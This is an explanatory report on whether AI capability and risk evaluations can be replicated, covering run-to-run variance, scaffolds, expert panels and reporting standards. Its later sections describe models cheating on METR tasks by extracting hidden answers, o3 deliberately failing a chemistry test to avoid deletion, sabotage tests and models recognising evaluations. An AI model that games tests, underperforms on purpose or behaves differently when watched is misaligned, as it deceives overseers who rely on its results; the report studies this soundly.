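| Score | The model broke into Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts | The two success rates differ by less than an agreed margin |
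| Capability claim | The model can break into a defended company network without human help | Different tasks support the same claim |
| Risk judgement | The model adds less than $50m a year in expected harm | Separate risk models put the harm on the same side of $50m |

Suppose a second team ran the Zero Energy test and the model succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts. If the true success rate were the same for both teams, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five. The results are therefore consistent with no real difference, but with so few runs they are also consistent with a large one. To measure the difference to within ten percentage points either way, each team would need about 190 runs if the model succeeded half the time. At Zero Energy's median cost of $168 a run, that would cost each team roughly $32,000.

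Whether two evaluations agree about a capability depends on how the claim is worded. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical after the model found unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and AISI separately found that the model could break into Zero Energy. AISI's result supports the rating, because the ability to carry out sophisticated attacks also qualifies a model as Critical. It is weaker support for OpenAI's finding that the model can discover unknown flaws, since a model can get through a network without finding a new flaw, for example by stealing passwords.

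Two teams can also agree on the score but disagree about what it means. In the biology laboratory trial, Rodriguez and colleagues counted the same 12 successes on the DNA task as the original researchers but explained many of the failures differently.

Two risk evaluations can agree on the size of the harm without agreeing on the decision, and vice versa. Estimates of $45 million and $55 million are close, but only the first is within a $50 million tolerance. Estimates of $100 million and $300 million are far apart, but both exceed that tolerance, so the model needs more safeguards.

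### When a second result differs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can fail a task that it completed on an earlier run. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, cite an experiment in which scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied noticeably over ten runs. A different score counts as a failure to replicate only if the gap is bigger than chance would explain.

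A team can often get an identical score by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. But this only repeats one outcome. If a model succeeds half the time and the chosen seed happens to give a success, every rerun with that seed will make it look as if the model never fails. Paskov and colleagues also recommend releasing the outputs of steps that nobody can reproduce exactly, so that others can at least check how those outputs were scored.

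A second team may get a higher score because it has a better scaffold. In the original study of the Cybench hacking puzzles, most models solved some puzzles that had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes, but without guidance, none solved a puzzle that had taken longer. Murray and colleagues report that AISI then tested a partly overlapping set of models with its own scaffold. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles that had taken people up to 32 minutes.

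AISI used a different set-up, so it didn't reproduce the original scores. The original finding that those models could solve some short puzzles still holds, but it would be wrong to conclude that they couldn't solve longer ones. A higher score counts against claims about what a model can't do, and a developer needs a claim of that kind to argue that a model is safe without safeguards.

If the hardest puzzle an AI model can solve is a 32-minute one rather than an 11-minute one, the judgement of risk may hardly change. In SaferAI's pilot study, experts' final estimates of a criminal group's chance of creating working malware averaged 28% when the model's limit was a 7-minute puzzle and 36% when it was a 42-minute one. Moving from 11 to 32 minutes falls within that range, so it would change the average estimate by at most about eight percentage points.

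A model can also change before anyone checks the result. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April failed the Cooling Tower test, and a newer version completed it in May. Repeating the April test on the newer version would have given a different result, even though AISI had made no mistake. Similarly, nobody could use the updated GPT-6.2 Astra to confirm SecureBio's finding that an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening.

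Tests of a newer version are useful evidence about the current risk, but they can't show whether the earlier result was right. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, other teams have only the records of the original tests. A complete record of a successful attack is fairly good evidence of the capability, because others can see what the model did. A record of a failure shows only that one attempt failed, so a working copy of the old model matters most for checking reassuring results.

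### When expert panels disagree

Experts' probabilities are harder to replicate than scores. In the pilot study, Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups and gave both the same data and procedure. One puzzle had taken the fastest human team about four hours. Assuming an AI model could solve it, three experts in one group estimated the criminals' chance of success at 55–60%, while the two who answered in the other group both estimated 33%. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five puzzles.

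Some of the gap could be due to chance because there were so few experts, but the groups had also settled on different arguments. The higher group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The lower group thought that the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real malware, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

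Discussion made the groups disagree more. Their average estimates for the four-hour puzzle went from 52% and 34% to 58% and 33%, mainly because one expert in the higher group moved from 40% to 55%. Consensus within a panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same answer.

This gap could change a decision. Suppose, as in the invented hospital example, that attacks cause $40 million of damage a year without AI, and that AI changes only this step, which succeeds 25% of the time without it. If AI raised that rate to 33%, it would add about $13 million of damage a year, and at 58% it would add about $53 million. If the tolerance were $50 million a year in added damage, the two groups would reach opposite conclusions.

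Before treating this as a failed replication, the organisers should check that both panels answered the same question. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts in the pilot study were making different assumptions. Some asked how strong the company's defences were, and it was unclear whether the AI model could solve a puzzle every time or only once.

Lorenz and Fritz found a clearer misunderstanding when they gave the questions from SaferAI's later ransomware study to panels of simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000, instead of the average over paying victims, so their estimates were too low. When Lorenz and Fritz made the question explicit, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median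 at every level of AI ability.

Panels of AI models are much easier to rerun than panels of people. A human study typically takes three to four months. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also pointed to the cost of human studies and the shortage of suitable experts. Barrett and colleagues suggest AI panels for safety cases partly because outsiders can't reproduce a probability that rests on private or subjective reasoning.

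A panel of simulated experts is easy to rerun, but its members may not give independent opinions. In the ransomware study, after the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views, the estimates of those on the same AI model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average. The same simulated expert's estimates differed by 4.4 points between two models. Five personas on one model therefore provide closer to one independent opinion than five.

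AI models can also agree with each other and disagree with people. Lorenz and Fritz reran a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, using two panels of AI models in place of the human experts. For 2050, under strong warming, the median estimate was about 65 mm for both AI panels and 120 mm for the human experts. The second AI panel would seem to have replicated the first, but nobody knows yet whether their estimate is right.

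### Standards of rigour

Paskov and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research institute RAND, propose four standards for evaluations that regulators may rely on:

- Internal validity means that the results are true of the test itself and don't come from flaws in the method, such as confusing questions or too few runs.
- External validity means that the results are a good guide to what the model would do outside the test.
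- Reproducibility means that the same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability means that different organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment. AISI's software Inspect, for example, gives them a common way to run and score tests.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in its standard of "high scientific and technical rigour". For internal validity, results must be "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". For external validity, the test must be "suitably calibrated" so that results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results" with the "same input data, computational techniques, code, and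 model evaluation conditions".

A developer can use public tools and technical standards as evidence of reproducibility, though portability isn't a separate requirement. It can also cite "reproductions by independent third parties", or securely give the AI Office enough data, code and documentation. A developer could therefore meet the reproducibility requirement before anyone had reproduced its test.

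The standard applies to model evaluations, but developers don't have to meet it in the lighter tests they run during development. It also doesn't cover estimates of risk, for which the Code asks for state-of-the-art methods and accepts a verdict such as "moderate". A developer's evaluation score could therefore be reproducible even if no outsider could derive the risk rating from it.

Even a reproducible test can measure the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which Meta tested for compliance with requests for harmful content. Anyone can download Llama 3 and cheaply train away its safeguards. If a hundred teams reran Meta's test and got the same refusal rate, they would still know little about how the model would behave once someone had removed those safeguards.

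If a test's tasks are flawed, reproducing it with the same tasks can make a wrong conclusion look more secure. A replication with different tasks has a better chance of exposing the flaw. The Code allows for this, since it normally requires both the developer and independent outsiders to run evaluations, but it doesn't specify what would count as agreement between their results.

### Requirements for a replicable practice

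Suppose a developer claims that its model can't take over a small company's network, and wants others to be able to check this. It would have to meet six requirements:

1. Fix the claim before testing. "The model succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts" can turn out to be false, while "the model has limited ability" is too vague. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy was useful because it was clear enough to be wrong.
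2. Specify the system, including the exact version, tools, safeguards and token limit. A name isn't enough, because, as the European Commission's Code puts it, there may be "many different versions of the same model".
3. Record the method, including the tasks, the scaffold, the marking rules and any runs left out. For a risk model, the record should include the scenarios and the experts' reasons. Murray and colleagues recommend established lists of attackers, targets and types of attack partly so that others can replicate the work.
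4. State the uncertainty. Ten failures in ten runs would not support the 10% claim, but 29 failures in 29 runs would, at the usual 95% level.
5. Agree with the second team on what will count as agreement, before either team sees the results.
6. Have an independent team do the check. The Code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The second team should also finish its own work before it sees the developer's answer.

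The rule for deciding whether the teams' results agree should depend on what they are comparing. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. A margin in percentage points makes sense for a probability, but a rule such as "within a factor of two" would be more useful for the number of attackers.

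*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined consensus for ratings on a five-point scale as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. In a panel of 20, at least 18 experts would have to be within one point of the median, and at least 13 exactly on it. Two panels could each meet this rule with different medians, so anyone replicating the study would also need a limit on the gap between the panels' medians.

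These requirements don't suit every kind of test. Expert red-teamers often can't fix the claim in advance because they don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Their discoveries are still valuable, and a second team can turn each one into a specific claim and test it.

### Forecasts of unprecedented harm

A forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened can meet all six requirements. A developer can specify the system and the scenario, record the experts' reasoning, state a range, and ask an independent panel to estimate the same probability. If the second panel agrees, it has replicated the judgement, but both panels could be making the same mistake, for example because they have read the same research.

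Events will rarely show which of two risk estimates is right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 5% a year, the chance is still about 60%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and by then the AI model would be long out of date.

Lorenz and Fritz propose testing the forecasters on questions with known answers. Their panels of simulated experts estimated how well an AI system would do on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the other systems' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value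 only 39% to 80% of the time.

Lorenz and Fritz also check whether estimates improve as the panel gets more relevant information. They treat passing both tests as necessary for trusting a panel, but not as proof that its risk estimates are right. This limit is sensible because predicting a benchmark score from twenty similar scores is much easier than predicting an epidemic without comparable data.

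Developers could commit in advance to using the more pessimistic assessment from two independent panels. This would sometimes delay a safe model, but a developer would gain nothing by looking for a more optimistic second panel after an unwelcome first result.

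## Why the same model gets different scores

To judge whether one team has replicated another's result, evaluators need to know how much a score varies for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Some of the variation is luck. The rest comes from the testers' choice of tasks, elicitation effort, scaffold and marking rules, and from whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Running more tasks averages out only part of this variation.

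### Luck and the choice of tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In ten identical runs with one scaffold, the model Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the problems. Across all the set-ups, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer that runs each model only once could therefore report a two-point improvement that is due to chance.

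Two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different plans. Bjarnason and colleagues tried setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The scores still varied, because the computers running the model round numbers and group requests slightly differently each time. With one scaffold, this setting also cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who chose it to get repeatable results would have understated what the model could do.

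Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work with business software, the Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while the Gemini model scored 0.10 and 0.70. The ranking of the two models therefore reversed between those runs.

The usual margin of error covers luck in the runs and luck in which tasks the testers happened to draw. Suppose a model solves half of 200 independent tasks. The 95% margin is:

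1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 6.9 percentage points

The true rate is probably between 43% and 57%, a margin of 7 points either way. But if the 200 tasks were 20 tasks in ten near-identical versions each, the margin could be as large as 22 points.

The formula also applies only to tasks of the same kind. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in three even if the two were equally hard for the model. More attempts would show whether Cooling Tower is harder, but not how the model would do on a third network.

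### Effort and scaffolds

To save money, testers limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, which can lower its score. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular let models use many more tokens than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. A developer with a capability threshold at 20% would conclude that the model is below the threshold in the first test and above it in the second.

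With the larger budget of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, a hundred tasks with ten runs each would cost about $10,000. AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, and METR's results suggest that it doesn't hold for all software tasks.

Academic studies often fall well short of this effort. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

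The 10.45 figure is partly guesswork, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may have been more careful in general, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was turned on. If a paper doesn't state this, a failure it reports is weak evidence about what the best models can't do.

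The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and reading files. Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a team of three roles, in which one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third rates the progress
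- a planner that writes a full plan, followed by an executor that carries it out.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from ReAct using a different web browsing tool from the other two scaffolds.

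The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. No single scaffold was best for every model, either. The three-role team beat ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Testers therefore can't assume that the best scaffold for one model is also the best for another.

### Why more tasks may not help

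Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model does with a typical scaffold, and that the model's true success rate varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 8 points. The tester runs 200 tasks with a single scaffold, and the model solves half of them. The variances from the two sources add:

- Tasks: 50 × 50 ÷ 200 = 12.5
- Scaffold: 8² = 64
- 95% margin: 1.96 × √(12.5 + 64) = 17 points

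The margin is more than twice the 7 points the tester would report by considering only the tasks. With four scaffolds, the scaffold variance falls to 64 ÷ 4 = 16 and the margin to about 10 points. The table shows results for other numbers of tasks, always divided evenly between the scaffolds.

| Total tasks | Scaffolds | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 17 points |
| 800 | 1 | 16 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 16 points |
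| 200 | 4 | 10 points |
| 800 | 4 | 9 points |

With one scaffold, the margin stays at 16 points or more no matter how many tasks the tester runs. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 800 tasks and 19 scaffolds.

These margins apply only if the tester already knows that the standard deviation is 8 points. If the tester had to estimate it from the same four scaffolds and got 8, the true value could be anything from about 5 to 30. The tester also has to decide what counts as a typical scaffold, since testing four versions of ReAct would make the margin look smaller than it is.

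Real test results show a similar limit. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine of the benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The study counts a model with two reasoning settings as two models. Most combinations of model, scaffold and task were missing, so Hardy and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in results.

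They express the result as a reliability between 0 and 1. At 1, new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind would put the models in the same order, while at 0 the ranking is all noise. For one benchmark, the formula is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T ÷ tasks + S ÷ scaffolds + E ÷ (tasks × scaffolds))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the variance from everything else. As the number of tasks grows, the T and E terms shrink towards zero, but S divided by the number of scaffolds stays the same.

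Suppose the true differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points, so M is 100, and the variances of 12.5 and 64 from the earlier example are specific to each model. Reliability with one scaffold is 100 ÷ 176.5, or 0.57. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.61, while running the original 200 tasks with four scaffolds would raise it to 0.78.

Hardy and colleagues found that adding unlimited tasks to the leaderboard's nine benchmarks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

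The estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of scientific programming tasks. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, respectively). But the intervals don't overlap, so the scaffold probably matters more on some benchmarks than on others.

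The same data rank complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) with a reliability of at least 0.935. That is the relevant figure for a company choosing a product, but it is less useful for judging dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can use the model with a different scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues found that scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they tested, which is a further problem for capability thresholds. If a scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that should have crossed a threshold may fall below it.

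Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks makes a ranking of general ability as an agent more reliable. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Fourteen tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. But a developer worried about cyberattacks would need several different cyber benchmarks, because adding customer-service tasks would make the results a less clear measure of cyber ability.

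### When a scaffold changes the question

Scores on tests of safe behaviour vary too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total. Gringras registered the plan for the main experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

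Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent design, changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model, and combines their replies. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

The models hadn't necessarily become less safe. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered an open question and a final step had to match their replies to the options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the format alone from multiple choice to open answers could move the score on the same questions by about 5 to 20 points. Open answers raised the sycophancy benchmark's score by 19.6 points but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 9.2.

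Some of the gap between the two formats may also come from the marking, because a program picked out the chosen option in multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones. Gringras compared the AI judge with a simpler program that identifies refusals by keywords, and found that the keyword program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. These opposite changes partly explain why the type of scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A developer that relied on the 0.5% figure and tested Opus without a scaffold would have missed its 16.8-point drop.

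Gringras advises against basing a release decision on a single composite safety score. He estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether the score is almost worthless or quite good. He recommends testing each model in every configuration that people will use.

This is sound advice for a developer with a few standard products, but nobody can test every scaffold that outside users might build. It is also unclear how far the result applies to severe harms, since the study's benchmarks measure milder problems. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work using software built with another model. Leaving Opus out of the analysis didn't change the main finding about map-reduce.

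### How to count cheating

Scoring is harder when a model gets the right answer by breaking the rules. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to score its work. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

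| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits Sol with skill at the task for exploiting a flaw in the test. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

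METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Its usual rule seems the most sensible for measuring skill at software work. The case for using it to measure cyberattack ability is less clear, because a model that can extract hidden information from a system has shown an ability that an attacker could use.

METR still made a risk judgement, concluding that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Another team could agree with that conclusion but get a time horizon twenty times as long as METR's lowest figure.

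Two teams could also use the same rule and get different scores because one catches more of the cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes using an AI monitor to find cheating and having people read transcripts before publishing results. The monitor can miss cases, and asking the model is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

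### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They tested OpenAI's o3 on chemistry and planted a note for it to find, according to which a high score would lead to deletion. o3 worked out the right answers but deliberately gave wrong ones so that it would fail. The experiment shows that a model can hide an ability, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so without such a note.

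AISI has put more work into measuring how often models recognise tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models acted as coding assistants inside an AI company, while another AI model played the user and made up the results of each action. Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways:

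- **Unprompted mentions.** An AI model searches the transcripts for any mention of a possible test, and people check the passages it flags.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The model sees two transcripts and has to decide which is more likely to come from a test.
- **Questions afterwards.** The model completes a task, and the researchers then ask whether it was a test.

Unprompted mentions show whether the model raises the possibility of a test without a hint. The other two measures show whether it could recognise a test if it tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned in writing first, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

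To find out how models recognise a test, Souly and colleagues also took real coding tasks that AISI staff had given to an AI assistant and ran them in the simulation. In the pairwise comparison, the best model picked out the simulated version only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. The models found the sabotage scenarios much easier to tell apart from real work, often because the situations seemed unusually sensitive.

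Suspicion caused by the task doesn't bias the result if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use. AISI can't easily check whether it would be, because few companies yet give AI models tasks this sensitive.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. Newer models also seem better at recognising tests. IAPS reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

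Counting how often a model mentions being tested may miss part of the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use. In each model, they found a layer where they could use the pattern to tell a test prompt from a real conversation prompt more than 70% of the time when shown one of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The pattern also barely helped predict which answers would mention a test.

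The tests included school maths problems and trick questions, which look different from ordinary conversations, so the pattern may partly reflect the style of the prompts. It doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests without mentioning them. But in the models where the researchers tried it, strengthening the "test" side of the pattern generally made the models mention tests more often, so the pattern has some connection to what they write. A low count of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

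### How tests can agree and be wrong

Evaluation awareness can raise the total risk, as described earlier, and can also make a wrong result look well replicated. Suppose a model sabotages 5% of tasks, except that it never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will sabotage only 1% of test tasks.

Suppose three independent teams with similar tests run 1,000 tasks each, and each finds about ten cases of sabotage. The combined 95% interval is roughly 0.6% to 1.4%, but the true rate in real use is 5%. More of these tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate, because the margin of error measures how much results vary and doesn't account for the bias all three teams share.

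The teams would learn more by varying how realistic their tests are. If a fourth team built tests that the model recognised only half the time, it would find sabotage in 2.5% of tasks. The rise from 1% to 2.5% would be a warning, and extending the trend to a test that the model never recognised would give the correct 5%.

This correction depends on knowing how often the model recognises a test. If the recognition rate for the first three teams were 90% instead of 80%, their 1% result would imply a true rate of 10%. The direction of the bias can also vary. OpenAI found that some models that often reasoned about a test's purpose behaved better in real use than in comparable tests.

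### Is the best score the only one that matters?

Someone worried about misuse could reply that most of this variation is irrelevant. Attackers will look for the scaffold and budget that work best, and they need only one set-up that gets a model through a company's defences. On this view, testers should report the highest score they can find and ignore the rest.

A developer should generally compare its capability threshold with the model's best score, after checking that the model didn't cheat to get it. An average over good and bad scaffolds would make a dangerous model look safer each time someone added a bad scaffold.

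The best score still needs a margin of error, because the set-up that produced it is often partly lucky. Suppose ten set-ups each have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each on a different set of 200 tasks. The best will score about 55% on average, and testing more set-ups tends to raise the best score further. Retesting the best set-up on new tasks removes this bias.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In one set-up tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the software problems on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure would be the better guide when attackers can keep trying unnoticed, and the 34.4% figure when their first failure would alert the defenders.

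A risk model also needs an estimate of how well typical attackers would do. If 10 of 100 criminal groups used the best scaffold and succeeded 60% of the time, while the other 90 succeeded 20% of the time, the average would be 24%. Applying the best score to all 100 groups would make the estimate of expected damage 2.5 times too high. That overestimate might not last long, because criminals share tools and most groups could soon be using the best scaffold.

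The argument is weaker for propensity, because if a model misbehaves without being asked to, the expected harm depends on how often it does so in the set-ups people actually use.

Scores from the weaker set-ups also help show how much better an attacker might do than the testers. If six quite different scaffolds score within two points of one another, a seventh is unlikely to add twenty. But if the scores differ by 28 points, as Opus 4.7's did on GAIA, the testers have little reason to think they have found the best scaffold. Similarly, models were still making progress on AISI's simulated networks at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI allowed, so they would probably have scored higher with a larger one.

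## Replication when tests and models are secret

A team that wants to replicate an evaluation needs to know how the first team ran it, but developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed question about modifying a virus could help an attacker, and so could an account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Some elicitation methods are also commercially valuable.

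A private test can still leak into the training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a Claude model review the company's risk assessment. The review noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data, and Anthropic called its criticisms fair.

Outsiders usually can't check for such leaks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford comparison of what AI companies disclose. Companies scored 40 out of 100 on average, and no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

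### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting how a model did on chemical and biological question sets. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** which danger the test is relevant to, which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
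- **Marking:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how well the markers agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and token limits.
- **Performance:** the scores, their margins of error, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how well people did on the test, who they were, and how much time and help they had. If nobody took the test, the developer should explain why.
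- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long its staff had to consider the results before release.

A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. All the information has to be in the model report, so readers don't have to piece it together from other papers.

Developers lose no points for leaving out sensitive details if they give those details to an independent body, such as AISI, and include a statement from that body. They can also black out most of the sample question. In one example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the name of the virus, the genetic changes and about a thousand words of laboratory procedure. Readers can still see what kind of answer the question requires and that its difficulty was about average for the test.

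This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust the independent body, and a single statement from that body isn't a replication. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the model version, the scaffold or the test may be private. They also score only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

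The standard doesn't yet cover red-teaming or trials with people, where the gaps may be larger. In the model reports Epoch AI examined, question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thought readers could clearly interpret only the question-set results, because the developers had given too little information about their other tests.

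### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which they had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one developer fully met eight of the 23 criteria they compared, and at least one partly met another eight. No developer met the other seven.

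Reporting on individual tests was usually much worse than this combined record. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three left out sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what results would have changed their conclusions.

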